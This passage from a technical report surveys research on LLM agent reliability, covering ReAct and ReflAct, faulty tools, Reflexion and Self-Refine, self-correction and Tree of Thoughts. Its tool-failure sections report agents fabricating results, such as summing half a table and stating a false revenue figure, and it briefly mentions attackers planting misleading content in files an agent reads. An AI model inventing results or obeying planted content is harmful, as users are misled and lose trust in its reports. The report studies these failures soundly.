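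The collapse is strong evidence that these agents depended on close examples. It does not show that thoughts are useless, because a model might need a close example to learn the game's rigid commands and still benefit from thinking between them. Claude 3 Opus, the best player of the four, fell from 56.6 percent to 30 percent with placebo thoughts. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 played only 60 games per condition, so a gap of a dozen points could be chance, but this drop of nearly 27 points probably isn't. The weaker models also had trouble acting on their thoughts. When GPT-3.5 Instruct wrote a thought, its next action was invalid 40 percent of the time, so even a good thought often could not help.

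The dependence on examples probably matters less for current agents, because developers now train models to use tools directly. Yao and colleagues found that ReAct was the worst of four methods for their smaller PaLM models with prompting alone, but became the best after they fine-tuned those models on 3,000 successful trajectories.

Doubts about the value of thoughts have more support. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, removed the chain of thought from four newer agents working with faulty tools. Correct answers barely changed, from 45.6 to 45.5 percent of runs, but fabricated answers, in which the agent asserts a wrong or unsupported result, rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. The thoughts did not help these agents complete more tasks, but did make them more likely to admit failure instead of inventing a result.

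### Reflecting on the situation instead of planning the next move

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) found that thoughts raised success in ALFWorld, but that a bad thought can seriously mislead the model. In one game, Llama 3.1 8B had to heat an apple. They stopped the game just before an action and inserted different thoughts. With no thought, heating the apple was the most likely action, but other actions also had substantial probability. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while a wrong thought shifted it towards unsuitable ones.

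They then measured how decisive the model was over 134 games, using entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more actions:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over the possible actions a.

Thoughts concentrated the model's choices on fewer actions, which helps only if the thoughts are right. The average entropy of its action choices was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithms are natural, that is like choosing evenly among three or four actions without thoughts and little more than one with them.

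Kim and colleagues blame ReAct's failures on its focus on the next action. In one run, an agent that needed a bar of soap took a bottle of soap from a cabinet, put it back, and planned to search the same cabinet again, which started a loop. Their alternative, ReflAct, instructs the model to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" before each action. A ReAct thought might be "I have found the spray bottle, so next I take it", whereas a ReflAct thought records where the agent is, what it has found and how that helps with the goal.

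The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld games won. One of the comparison agents made a plan at the start and then acted without further thoughts.

| Model | No thoughts | One plan at the start | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 30.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |

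Kim and colleagues report that ReflAct improved on ReAct by 36.4 percent in this game. That figure is the average of four relative gains, the largest of which came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose success rate more than doubled. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gain was 2.3 percentage points, or three games out of 134. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, ReflAct's success rate was 0 to 5.7 percentage points higher than ReAct's.

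A single plan at the start did at least as well as ReAct for every model in the table, which supports Verma and colleagues' claim that placing thoughts between actions is not what helps. The result was different on ScienceWorld, where Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 14.7 percent of tasks with one plan and 27.5 percent with ReAct, perhaps because a weak model loses track of a plan it made many steps earlier.

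Kim and colleagues also compared which games each agent lost, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. ReAct lost some games that the agent without thoughts had won, so thinking introduced new failures. ReflAct was never the only agent to lose a game. In one run, the ReflAct agent tried to cool a lettuce in the fridge while standing at a countertop, the same kind of mistake as cleaning the knife from across the room, and got the reply "Nothing happens". This time the agent noted in its next thought that it had to be at the fridge, went there and finished the task.

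The agent recovered in that run, but ReflAct's higher success rates could come from better recovery (a higher r in the toy model), fewer mistakes (a lower e), or both. Measuring each effect separately would require planting errors. Merely stating the situation or the goal doesn't seem to be enough to produce the benefit, since Llama 3.1 8B did worse that way than with ReAct. ReflAct also did better on its first attempts than ReAct did after several rounds of Reflexion, in which an agent writes itself lessons from failed attempts.

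### When the tool is wrong

ReflAct's agent recovered because the game accurately reported that nothing had happened, but tools are not always so reliable. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) interfered with the tools used by six models across 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files and booking travel. In some trials, a tool returned an explicit error because it had timed out, disappeared or had a parameter renamed. In others, it returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent. Each fault occurred once. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

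Agents reacted to 91.3 percent of explicit errors and 58.8 percent of wrong results. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of comparable trials where nothing was wrong, so some of their reactions to wrong results were probably due to chance. Tsui found that models correct mistakes from the user more readily than mistakes in their own responses. Tool results also come from outside the model, but these agents evidently did not check them reliably.

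Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it left the files, bookings and so on in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time, so that is the baseline. Runs with a fault matched 60.4 percent of the time after a wrong result, 59.6 percent after a timeout and 39.9 percent after a tool disappeared. Wrong results look almost harmless by this measure, but it doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, and an agent can report a false number even when it leaves every file in order.

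Agents in these trials repeated themselves less exactly than those in Yao and colleagues' runs. After a fault, they called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of trials, depending on the fault, but repeated an identical call that many times in less than 2 percent. The models may have improved, though Kraishan also sampled tokens with some randomness, which makes exact repetition less likely.

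Kaynar and colleagues caught the false reports by grading the final answers. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and made the tools fail in nine ways, for a total of 2,100 runs. An "honest failure" below is a run in which the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
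| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Incomplete data caused the most fabrication. In one task, a tool returned half of the rows in a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Faults of this kind led to fabrication in 38.3 percent of runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3 percent of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1 percent in honest failure. Kaynar and colleagues then kept the fault at the same point in the task and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2 percent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0 percent when it returned an explicit refusal.

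Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in only 7.0 percent of runs. When the data was incomplete or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of runs. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, because the agent accepts bad data when it first arrives and builds on it.

Simple instructions did not solve the problem. Kraishan told two of the models to check briefly after each call whether the result matched what they expected, but detection did not improve. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report missing data and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall but did not fall for incomplete data, because an agent cannot report a gap it has not noticed.

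An outside check worked better. Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supervise the agents after an error appeared, and used ordinary code to check whether the values in an answer matched the tool outputs. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent of runs, and fabrication fell to 10.8 percent. When the data was incomplete, fabrication still occurred in 32.1 percent of runs. If a tool returns only half a table, a correct sum of that half still matches the tool's output, so detecting the error requires separate information, such as how many rows the table should have.

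The two studies seem to conflict on whether more reasoning helps. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models reacted to 9.3 percentage points fewer faults and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, removing the thoughts led to more fabrication, and the agent that fabricated least was a reasoning model. Part of the explanation may be that Kraishan's judge saw only what an agent wrote after the tool result, so a reasoning model that detected a fault and worked around it without mentioning it would count as having missed it. Kraishan's three pairs of models are too few to describe reasoning models in general, and neither study tested the strongest systems of late 2026.

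Other benchmarks point to the same weakness. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) altered tool descriptions, user requests, tool outputs and running conditions in 15,456 single-call tests of seven models. Altered tool outputs caused the most trouble. Recurring faults may also do more harm than Kraishan's single faults. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), randomly rejecting 10 percent of tool calls noticeably lowered performance at every task length and difficulty. Attackers can also plant misleading content in the pages and files that an agent reads.

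### Finding the first wrong step

When an agent fails, the cause may lie many steps before the visible mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that stays hidden until tests fail later. Searching for the decision that caused a failure is called failure attribution.

Researchers define the step to blame for a failure in slightly different ways. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *FALAT* (2026) calls an error decisive if correcting it would rescue the final outcome. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 3, corrects it at step 5, and gets the answer wrong because it adds up only half of a table at step 9. Step 9 is the decisive error under both definitions, even though the misread date came first. If the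 agent instead makes two unrelated errors that would each ruin the answer, correcting only one would not rescue the outcome, so neither is decisive by *FALAT*'s definition.

Models have been poor at locating the step where an agent went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tries three strategies: reading the whole trajectory at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly halving the span that could contain the error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes as miserable even frontier models' accuracy at locating the exact step. Theron's judge did much better at finding the first error in mathematical solutions. It was a newer model, but the task was also easier. A reader can check a line of algebra against the lines before it, whereas an agent's step may depend on an observation from dozens of steps earlier. A search that looks like a mistake in hindsight may also have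 been reasonable at the time.

Newer methods therefore trace which steps depend on which. *FALAT* follows these dependencies back from the failure, then rechecks the steps around the most likely cause. On Who&When, it located the decisive step more accurately than earlier methods. *DeFA* (2026) builds a graph of the dependencies, and its accuracy fell when the researchers removed the links that track how errors spread. All such scores depend on people having labelled the right step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that these labels are often ambiguous, so a method may be marked wrong for choosing a different step that was equally at fault.

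## Does asking a model to criticise its own work repair bad steps or add new ones?

A model that reads an agent's failed trajectory often cannot tell which step caused the failure. Self-critique requires a model to judge its own work similarly and then improve it. If the model misses an error, the wrong answer stays, and if it sees an error that isn't there, it may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

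### Draft, comment, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model M do three jobs, each with its own prompt of worked examples. For a question x, the loop runs as follows:

1. The model writes a draft, y₀ = M(p_gen, x).
2. The model reads the question and the latest draft and writes a comment on it, fbₜ = M(p_fb, x, yₜ).
3. The loop ends if the comment contains a signal to stop, or after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments).
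4. Otherwise the model writes a new draft, yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ), and the loop returns to step 2.

The commenting prompt contains only the latest draft, while the revising prompt contains every draft and comment so far. Madaan and colleagues keep this history so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes, but this also means that a false comment stays in the prompt for every later revision. The separate commenting prompt should help the model detect mistakes, because it presents the draft as text to review rather than as the model's own unfinished response. Tsui found that models often fail to correct mistakes in their own unfinished responses.

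Self-Refine did well on tasks without a single right answer. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its original ones 74.6 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the three models tested gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 percentage points. In 94 percent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although only 74.8 percent of its first answers were right. Even if all its other feedback caught real errors, ChatGPT must have approved about three-quarters of its wrong answers. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source identified whether the current answer was wrong.

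Madaan and colleagues also read 35 successful and 35 failed refinements in mathematics and code optimisation. In 33 percent of the failures, the model's comment put the error in the wrong place, and in 61 percent it suggested an unsuitable fix. In the other 6 percent, the model applied a good suggestion incorrectly. In a third of the successes, the revision improved the work even though the comment was partly wrong.

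### Lessons for the next attempt

Self-Refine revises a single piece of work. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had an agent start the whole task again with written advice from its earlier failures:

1. The actor, which can be a ReAct agent, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a model, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or a comparison with the known answer.
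3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
4. The program stores the reflection, restarts the task and puts the stored reflections in the actor's prompt. It usually keeps only the last one to three.

In the household game ALFWorld, up to three reflections replace the failed run in the agent's context, removing its false beliefs and repeated commands. Shinn and colleagues triggered a reflection when the agent had received the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 games. A comparison agent that restarted under the same rule but wrote no reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds, so the reflections contributed something beyond extra attempts.

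A reflection can help even when its diagnosis is doubtful. In one game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. Its reflection blamed the failure on not looking for the lamp first, but also noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, the agent still took the mug before using the lamp, and it succeeded because it now had the lamp's location.

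Reflections did not help on every task. Shinn and colleagues stopped their test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful.

Reflexion also doesn't check whether a stored reflection is true, and its memory limit removes old reflections whether they are good or bad. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses this design, storing up to three reflections and removing the oldest first. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each lesson by how well the attempts behind it went, and a model uses those scores to merge, promote or delete lessons. On the two hardest levels of a set of physics puzzles, where models without this help almost always failed, GPT-6 Astra reached 100 and 76 percent with the stored lessons. Those agents could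 run experiments in a simulator, so the result shows the value of written lessons combined with external feedback, not how well a model can judge its own work unaided.

### When the model writes its own tests

In Reflexion's programming experiments, GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for each task, ran its program against them, and reflected on any failures. The interpreter's output is external feedback, but GPT-4 wrote the expected results itself, so if it misunderstood the task, the tests could be wrong too.

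Self-criticism can break a correct program when the test it relies on is wrong. In a constructed example, a model is asked to count the days between two dates, including both. It writes a correct program, along with a test that expects 4 days from Monday to Friday. The program returns 5, which is correct, and fails the test. The model's reflection reads: "I counted one day too many. Next time I should not add one at the end." The next program returns 4 and passes, and the loop submits it. If another test had caught the new mistake, the false advice would still have been in the prompt for the next attempt.

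Shinn and colleagues measured how often the tests misjudged Python and Rust programs on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Programs that passed the tests but were wrong | Programs that failed the tests but were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | 1 | 40 |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60.0 | 68.0 | 13 | 37 |
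| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | 16 | 51 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | 16 | 59 |

The second-to-last column is a share of all programs that passed the tests, and the last column is a share of all programs that failed them. On MBPP in Python, more than half of the programs that failed the tests were correct.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the loss on MBPP in Python to false passes. Of the programs that passed their tests, 16.3 percent were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval in Python. False passes can explain why Reflexion gained little, but not, by themselves, why it scored below GPT-4 alone. If a wrong first program passes, GPT-4 alone would have submitted the same program. MBPP in Rust had about as many false passes, yet the score rose. Unless the drop was chance, the loop must have turned some right programs into wrong ones, most likely after a faulty test rejected them. Shinn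 and colleagues consider such false failures the lesser problem, because the model may identify the test as wrong and keep its program.

They also tested the method with parts removed on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent. Reflecting without any tests lowered this to 52 percent, because the agent had no signal that it was finished and kept making harmful edits. Tests without reflection left it at 60 percent, and the full method reached 68 percent. The drop and the gain each amount to only four problems.

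### When a round of critique pays

Whether critique helps depends on how often it fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. Let a be the accuracy before a round of critique, b the chance that the round breaks a right answer, and f the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Right answers that survive make up a(1 − b) of the total, and newly fixed ones add (1 − a)f. The new accuracy is therefore

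a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting a gives a change of (1 − a)f − ab, so critique helps only if

f/b > a/(1 − a).

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and critique breaks 10 percent of its right answers. Because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones, critique must fix more than 40 percent of the wrong answers to raise accuracy. Fixing 30 percent of them would lower accuracy to 78 percent (72 + 6), while fixing 50 percent would raise it to 82 percent (72 + 10). The requirement becomes stricter as models improve, because there are more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. At 95 percent accuracy, the fraction of wrong answers fixed has to be more than 19 times the fraction of right answers broken.

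If b and f stay the same from round to round, this is the two-state model from the start of the report, with b as the chance of derailing and f as the chance of returning. Accuracy moves towards f/(f + b) from any starting point. That limit is 75 percent in the first case above and 83 percent in the second, so a model that starts at 80 percent gets worse in the first and better in the second. In practice, f probably falls after the first round, because the remaining errors are the ones the model often fails to detect.

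A model fixes a wrong answer only if it flags the answer and then produces a right one, and it breaks a right answer only if it wrongly flags the answer and then produces a wrong one. A perfect checker that stops the loop at the first right answer never flags a right answer, so b, the chance of breaking one, is zero and critique can't lower accuracy.

### Gains that relied on the right answer

Some early reports of successful self-correction used such a checker. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, point out that Reflexion and another early method compared the model's answers with the correct ones to decide when to stop. Reflexion did this in its HotpotQA experiment. Huang's team repeated this kind of test, then removed the correct answers so that the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, which they call intrinsic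 self-correction. The table gives accuracy in percent. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and questions | First answer | Critique, stopping once the answer is right | One round, own judgement | Two rounds, own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
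| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain disappeared once the model had to rely on its own judgement. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after it criticised its own answers, so the critique must have turned at least about half of the right answers into wrong ones. If it also corrected some wrong answers, it spoiled even more right ones. Huang and colleagues think that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so a request to find problems pushes the model towards another option.

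Random guessing would also achieve most of the large gain on CommonSenseQA when the right answers are available. Each question has five options, so a program that picked randomly among those not yet ruled out would fix half of the wrong answers in two tries. This would bring GPT-3.5 to about 88 percent, compared with 89.7 percent with critique.

Some of the losses are small. Huang and colleagues tested every model except GPT-3.5 on only 200 questions per set, or 100 for HotpotQA, so a change of one or two points is at most four questions. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5 percent to between 88 and 91 percent, depending on the wording of the request and the number of rounds. Llama 2 70B's fell from 62 to 36.5 percent after two rounds with the default wording, a drop much too large to be chance. No wording they tried made either model more accurate than its first answers.

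In one of their successful examples, the model corrected its answer despite misidentifying its mistake. A woman invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, so it allowed for the absences twice and got $18. When asked to look again, it wrongly criticised its use of 0.75 bags per invited guest, a figure given in the question. It then recalculated, multiplying 16 by three-quarters, and got the right answer, $24.

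Huang and colleagues also found that the apparent benefit of critique in one of Self-Refine's tests came from clearer instructions. The model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require it to use them all, but the commenting prompt asked for missing concepts. In Madaan and colleagues' results for ChatGPT, refinement raised coverage from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8 percent of the concepts, and refinement reduced this to 75.1 percent.

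Critique also uses computation that could be used for more attempts. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which three copies of a model debate their answers to GSM8K problems. After one round of debate, which takes six responses in total, accuracy was 83.2 percent. Sampling six independent answers and taking the most common one gave 85.3 percent.

### Critique against an exact checker

Some problems have a checker that does not need to know the answer in advance. A program can confirm that a timetable has no clashes without having seen a solution. Many researchers expected language models to benefit from self-critique for a similar reason, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested that expectation with GPT-4 on four kinds of problem:

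- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no linked points share a colour.
- In Blocksworld, it plans a series of moves to rearrange stacked blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with the actions and objects renamed to hide what they are.

Each kind had 100 problems. In one condition, GPT-4 judged its own answers and tried again after each rejection, for up to 15 rounds. In others, an exact checker judged the answers instead and reported either just that an answer was wrong or what the first error was. In the last condition, GPT-4 received the original question up to 15 times, with no feedback or history, until the checker accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and the last column shows how often GPT-4 rejected right answers in a separate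 analysis.

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | Checker reports only "wrong" | Checker names first error | Fresh attempts, no feedback | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 21 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 96 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 15 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 97 |

When starting accuracy is 16 percent, critique raises it whenever f is more than about a fifth of b, which should have been easy to achieve. But GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring, so to succeed it had to find another correct one and then accept it. Its criticisms of the colourings mentioned links that did not exist and colours it had not used. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

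The exception was Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected few correct plans and critiquing its own plans raised its score from 40 to 55 percent, though the exact checker still did better. Self-critique can therefore help when the model is a reasonable judge and has plenty of room to improve.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from having many guesses and a reliable checker, while the content of the feedback hardly mattered. That fits three of the four problems, but not Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised success from 60 to 87 percent, while even 25 fresh attempts solved only 72 percent. A true and specific criticism can evidently help much more than another guess, at least when the model can handle the problem well enough to use it.

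### Finding an error and fixing it

These results leave open whether models struggle to find errors or to fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle. Each chain has a label marking its first logical error, if it has one. For four kinds of puzzle, at least three people labelled every chain and almost always agreed. A program labelled most of the chains for the fifth, Dyck languages, which involves closing brackets in the right order.

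GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the errors, but it scored only 52.9 percent overall on a task that people without special expertise could do. Asking about each step separately usually located errors better than asking once about the whole chain, though it also raised more false alarms.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix errors, Tyen and colleagues used the labels to go back to the faulty step. The model received the chain up to just before the error and sampled a new step, with up to eight tries to get one that differed from the original. It then finished the chain. For comparison, they repeated this from a randomly chosen step. The middle columns below give b and f in percent. The break-even columns give f/(f + b), the accuracy above which the procedure does more harm than good.

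| Puzzle | Right answers broken, known error | Wrong answers fixed, known error | Break-even accuracy, known error | Break-even accuracy, random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.1 | 23.5 | 68 | 43 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 6.7 | 43.9 | 87 | 75 |
| Logical deduction | 11.4 | 36.9 | 76 | 62 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0 | 18.0 | 100 | 54 |
| Dyck languages | 6.8 | 18.1 | 73 | 24 |

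The procedure was useful over a much wider range of starting accuracies when the location of the error was known. It could still break right answers, because some chains contain an error and reach the right answer anyway. For the shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50 percent would rise to 68.6 percent, but one starting at 99 percent would fall to 92.8 percent. The estimates of b, the share of right answers that become wrong, are rough because most of the puzzles had only 45 chains with right answers, so the 6.7 percent for the shuffled objects represents three chains.

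Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding errors is the main bottleneck and that models can correct them robustly. There is good evidence for the first claim, but "robustly" is too strong. Even with the exact location of the error, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every puzzle. Results were similar in the later experiment where the faulty step in a model's own working was identified. The procedure also involves no criticism, since the model never learns what was wrong with the step. The test therefore measures how well the model does when it tries again from the right place.

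A model can gain from correcting its work even if it is sometimes pointed to the wrong step. Tyen and colleagues simulated this with PaLM 2 and found that, for most puzzles, the gains exceeded the losses once the location was right about 60 to 70 percent of the time. No model they tested located errors that accurately overall. They also trained a smaller PaLM 2 model just to find errors. It beat the large one on four of the five puzzles, but its best score was only 38 percent.

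Newer models are much better at finding these errors. Von Recum and colleagues reran BIG-Bench Mistake before their own injection experiments, and the table below compares some of their results with Tyen and colleagues' scores for GPT-4. R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and o3 is OpenAI's reasoning model from 2025. Each score is the percentage of chains in which the model picked the right step or correctly reported no error.

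| Puzzle | GPT-4, whole chain at once | GPT-4, best of three prompts | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 29.2 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 25.0 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 78.3 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
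| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 44.3 | 35.8 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |

Von Recum and colleagues compare o3 with GPT-4's whole-chain scores, which makes o3's improvement look larger than it is on some puzzles. GPT-4 nearly matched o3 on shuffled objects when it reasoned about each step separately, but o3 was far ahead on arithmetic and Dyck languages even against GPT-4's best prompt.

Training for reasoning seems to account for only part of the progress. The Instruct version of Qwen3-30B, which does not reason at length before answering, did about as well as the Thinking version on arithmetic and shuffled objects. Both were well above GPT-4's whole-chain scores on those tasks, but the Instruct version almost always failed on word sorting. R1-Distill-Llama-70B did worse than GPT-4 on two puzzles despite its reasoning training.

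Von Recum and colleagues take the results as a sign that reasoning models can identify their own errors. But PaLM 2 had written the chains, so the models were judging another model's work. The benchmark has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen parts of it in training and may perform worse on other material. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a correct solution alongside a wrong one and found that they still had trouble locating the error.

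On four of the five puzzles, o3 finds errors with more than the 60 to 70 percent accuracy at which backtracking began to help in Tyen and colleagues' simulation, and on word sorting it falls within that range. This suggests self-critique has become more useful since the 2023 experiments, but the threshold was based on how well PaLM 2 could retry a step. In the new run of the benchmark, models only had to find errors, so there are no values of b or f for o3. A model that finds errors better should break fewer right answers and fix more wrong ones. But it probably also gets more answers right to begin with, so each false alarm is more likely to affect a right answer.

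## Does searching over many possible steps protect against a bad one?

Self-critique works on one line of reasoning at a time, and the model usually still has its earlier mistakes in its context while it tries to fix them. Tree search keeps several partial solutions separate, so a bad step in one never enters the others. But the program must choose which to continue, and it can discard the right one.

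### How Tree of Thoughts works

The best-known method of this kind comes from Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*. (Its first author also led the work on ReAct.) They call a problem x together with the thoughts so far a state, s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]. Each state is a point where the tree can branch, and the search repeats three operations:

1. The model proposes several next thoughts from a state. It can write them independently, which works well for long thoughts such as a paragraph, or list them in a single response, which avoids duplicates when the thoughts are short.
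2. The model, under a different prompt, scores the new states. It can rate each one separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or compare them and vote for the best.
3. A search algorithm uses the scores to decide which states to extend and which to prune.

Somebody has to decide in advance how much text counts as one thought. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied, promising candidates and big enough for the evaluator to judge.

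Yao and colleagues used two search algorithms. Breadth-first search considers all the states at one depth together, keeps the b states with the highest scores (the beam), and drops the rest before moving down a level. Depth-first search follows the most promising thought as far as it can. If a state's score falls to a set threshold, the search prunes that state and everything that could follow from it, backtracks to the previous state, and tries the next-best thought there.

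### One puzzle and one wrong verdict

In the Game of 24, the model must use each of four numbers once to make 24. Each thought is an equation that replaces two numbers with their result, so a solution takes three thoughts. The only solution for 1, 5, 5 and 5 is 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5), so the search must find 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, then 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, then 5 × 4.8 = 24.

Suppose the model proposes six first steps and the search keeps the best five. The verdicts in this example are invented.

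| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Evaluator's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 = 25 | 1, 5, 25 | No | Sure | Kept |
| 5 − 1 = 4 | 4, 5, 5 | No | Maybe | Kept |
| 5 + 1 = 6 | 5, 5, 6 | No | Maybe | Kept |
| 5 + 5 = 10 | 1, 5, 10 | No | Maybe | Kept |
| 1 × 5 = 5 | 5, 5, 5 | No | Maybe | Kept |
| 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 | 0.2, 5, 5 | Yes | Impossible | Pruned |

The evaluator rates the first state "sure" because 25 − 1 = 24, even though this leaves the 5 unused. It rejects the last because the numbers look too small, and the method relies on quick judgements like this to eliminate bad states. The search must now fail, even if the model makes no further calculation errors. Yao and colleagues rated each state three times, which protects against a random slip but not against a mistake that the evaluator makes every time.

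A single chain of thought that began with 5 × 5 = 25 would probably have failed too. The tree contained the right first step, and the five bad ones had not affected it. Branching keeps a bad step out of the other branches' context, but the search then relies on the evaluator to tell good steps from bad ones.

In the original experiment, searching over steps solved far more games than sampling whole chains of thought. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games in May 2023. A single chain solved 4 percent of them, and the most common answer from 100 chains solved 9 percent. Tree of Thoughts solved 45 percent with a beam of one and 74 percent with a beam of five. One tree search generated about as much text as 100 chains, but at least one of the 100 chains was right in only 49 percent of games. About 60 percent of the chains had already gone wrong in their first equation, which helps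 explain why comparing first steps was so useful. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) has since reported 81 percent on the same game with fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts.

Success in this game depended more on proposing good steps than on scoring them. When Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 only for scoring, the success rate fell from 74 to 64 percent, but it fell to 31 percent when they did so only for proposing. A three-step puzzle with small numbers is easy to score, and many puzzles have more than one good first step. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) can start with either bracket, so the search can lose one of those first steps and still succeed.

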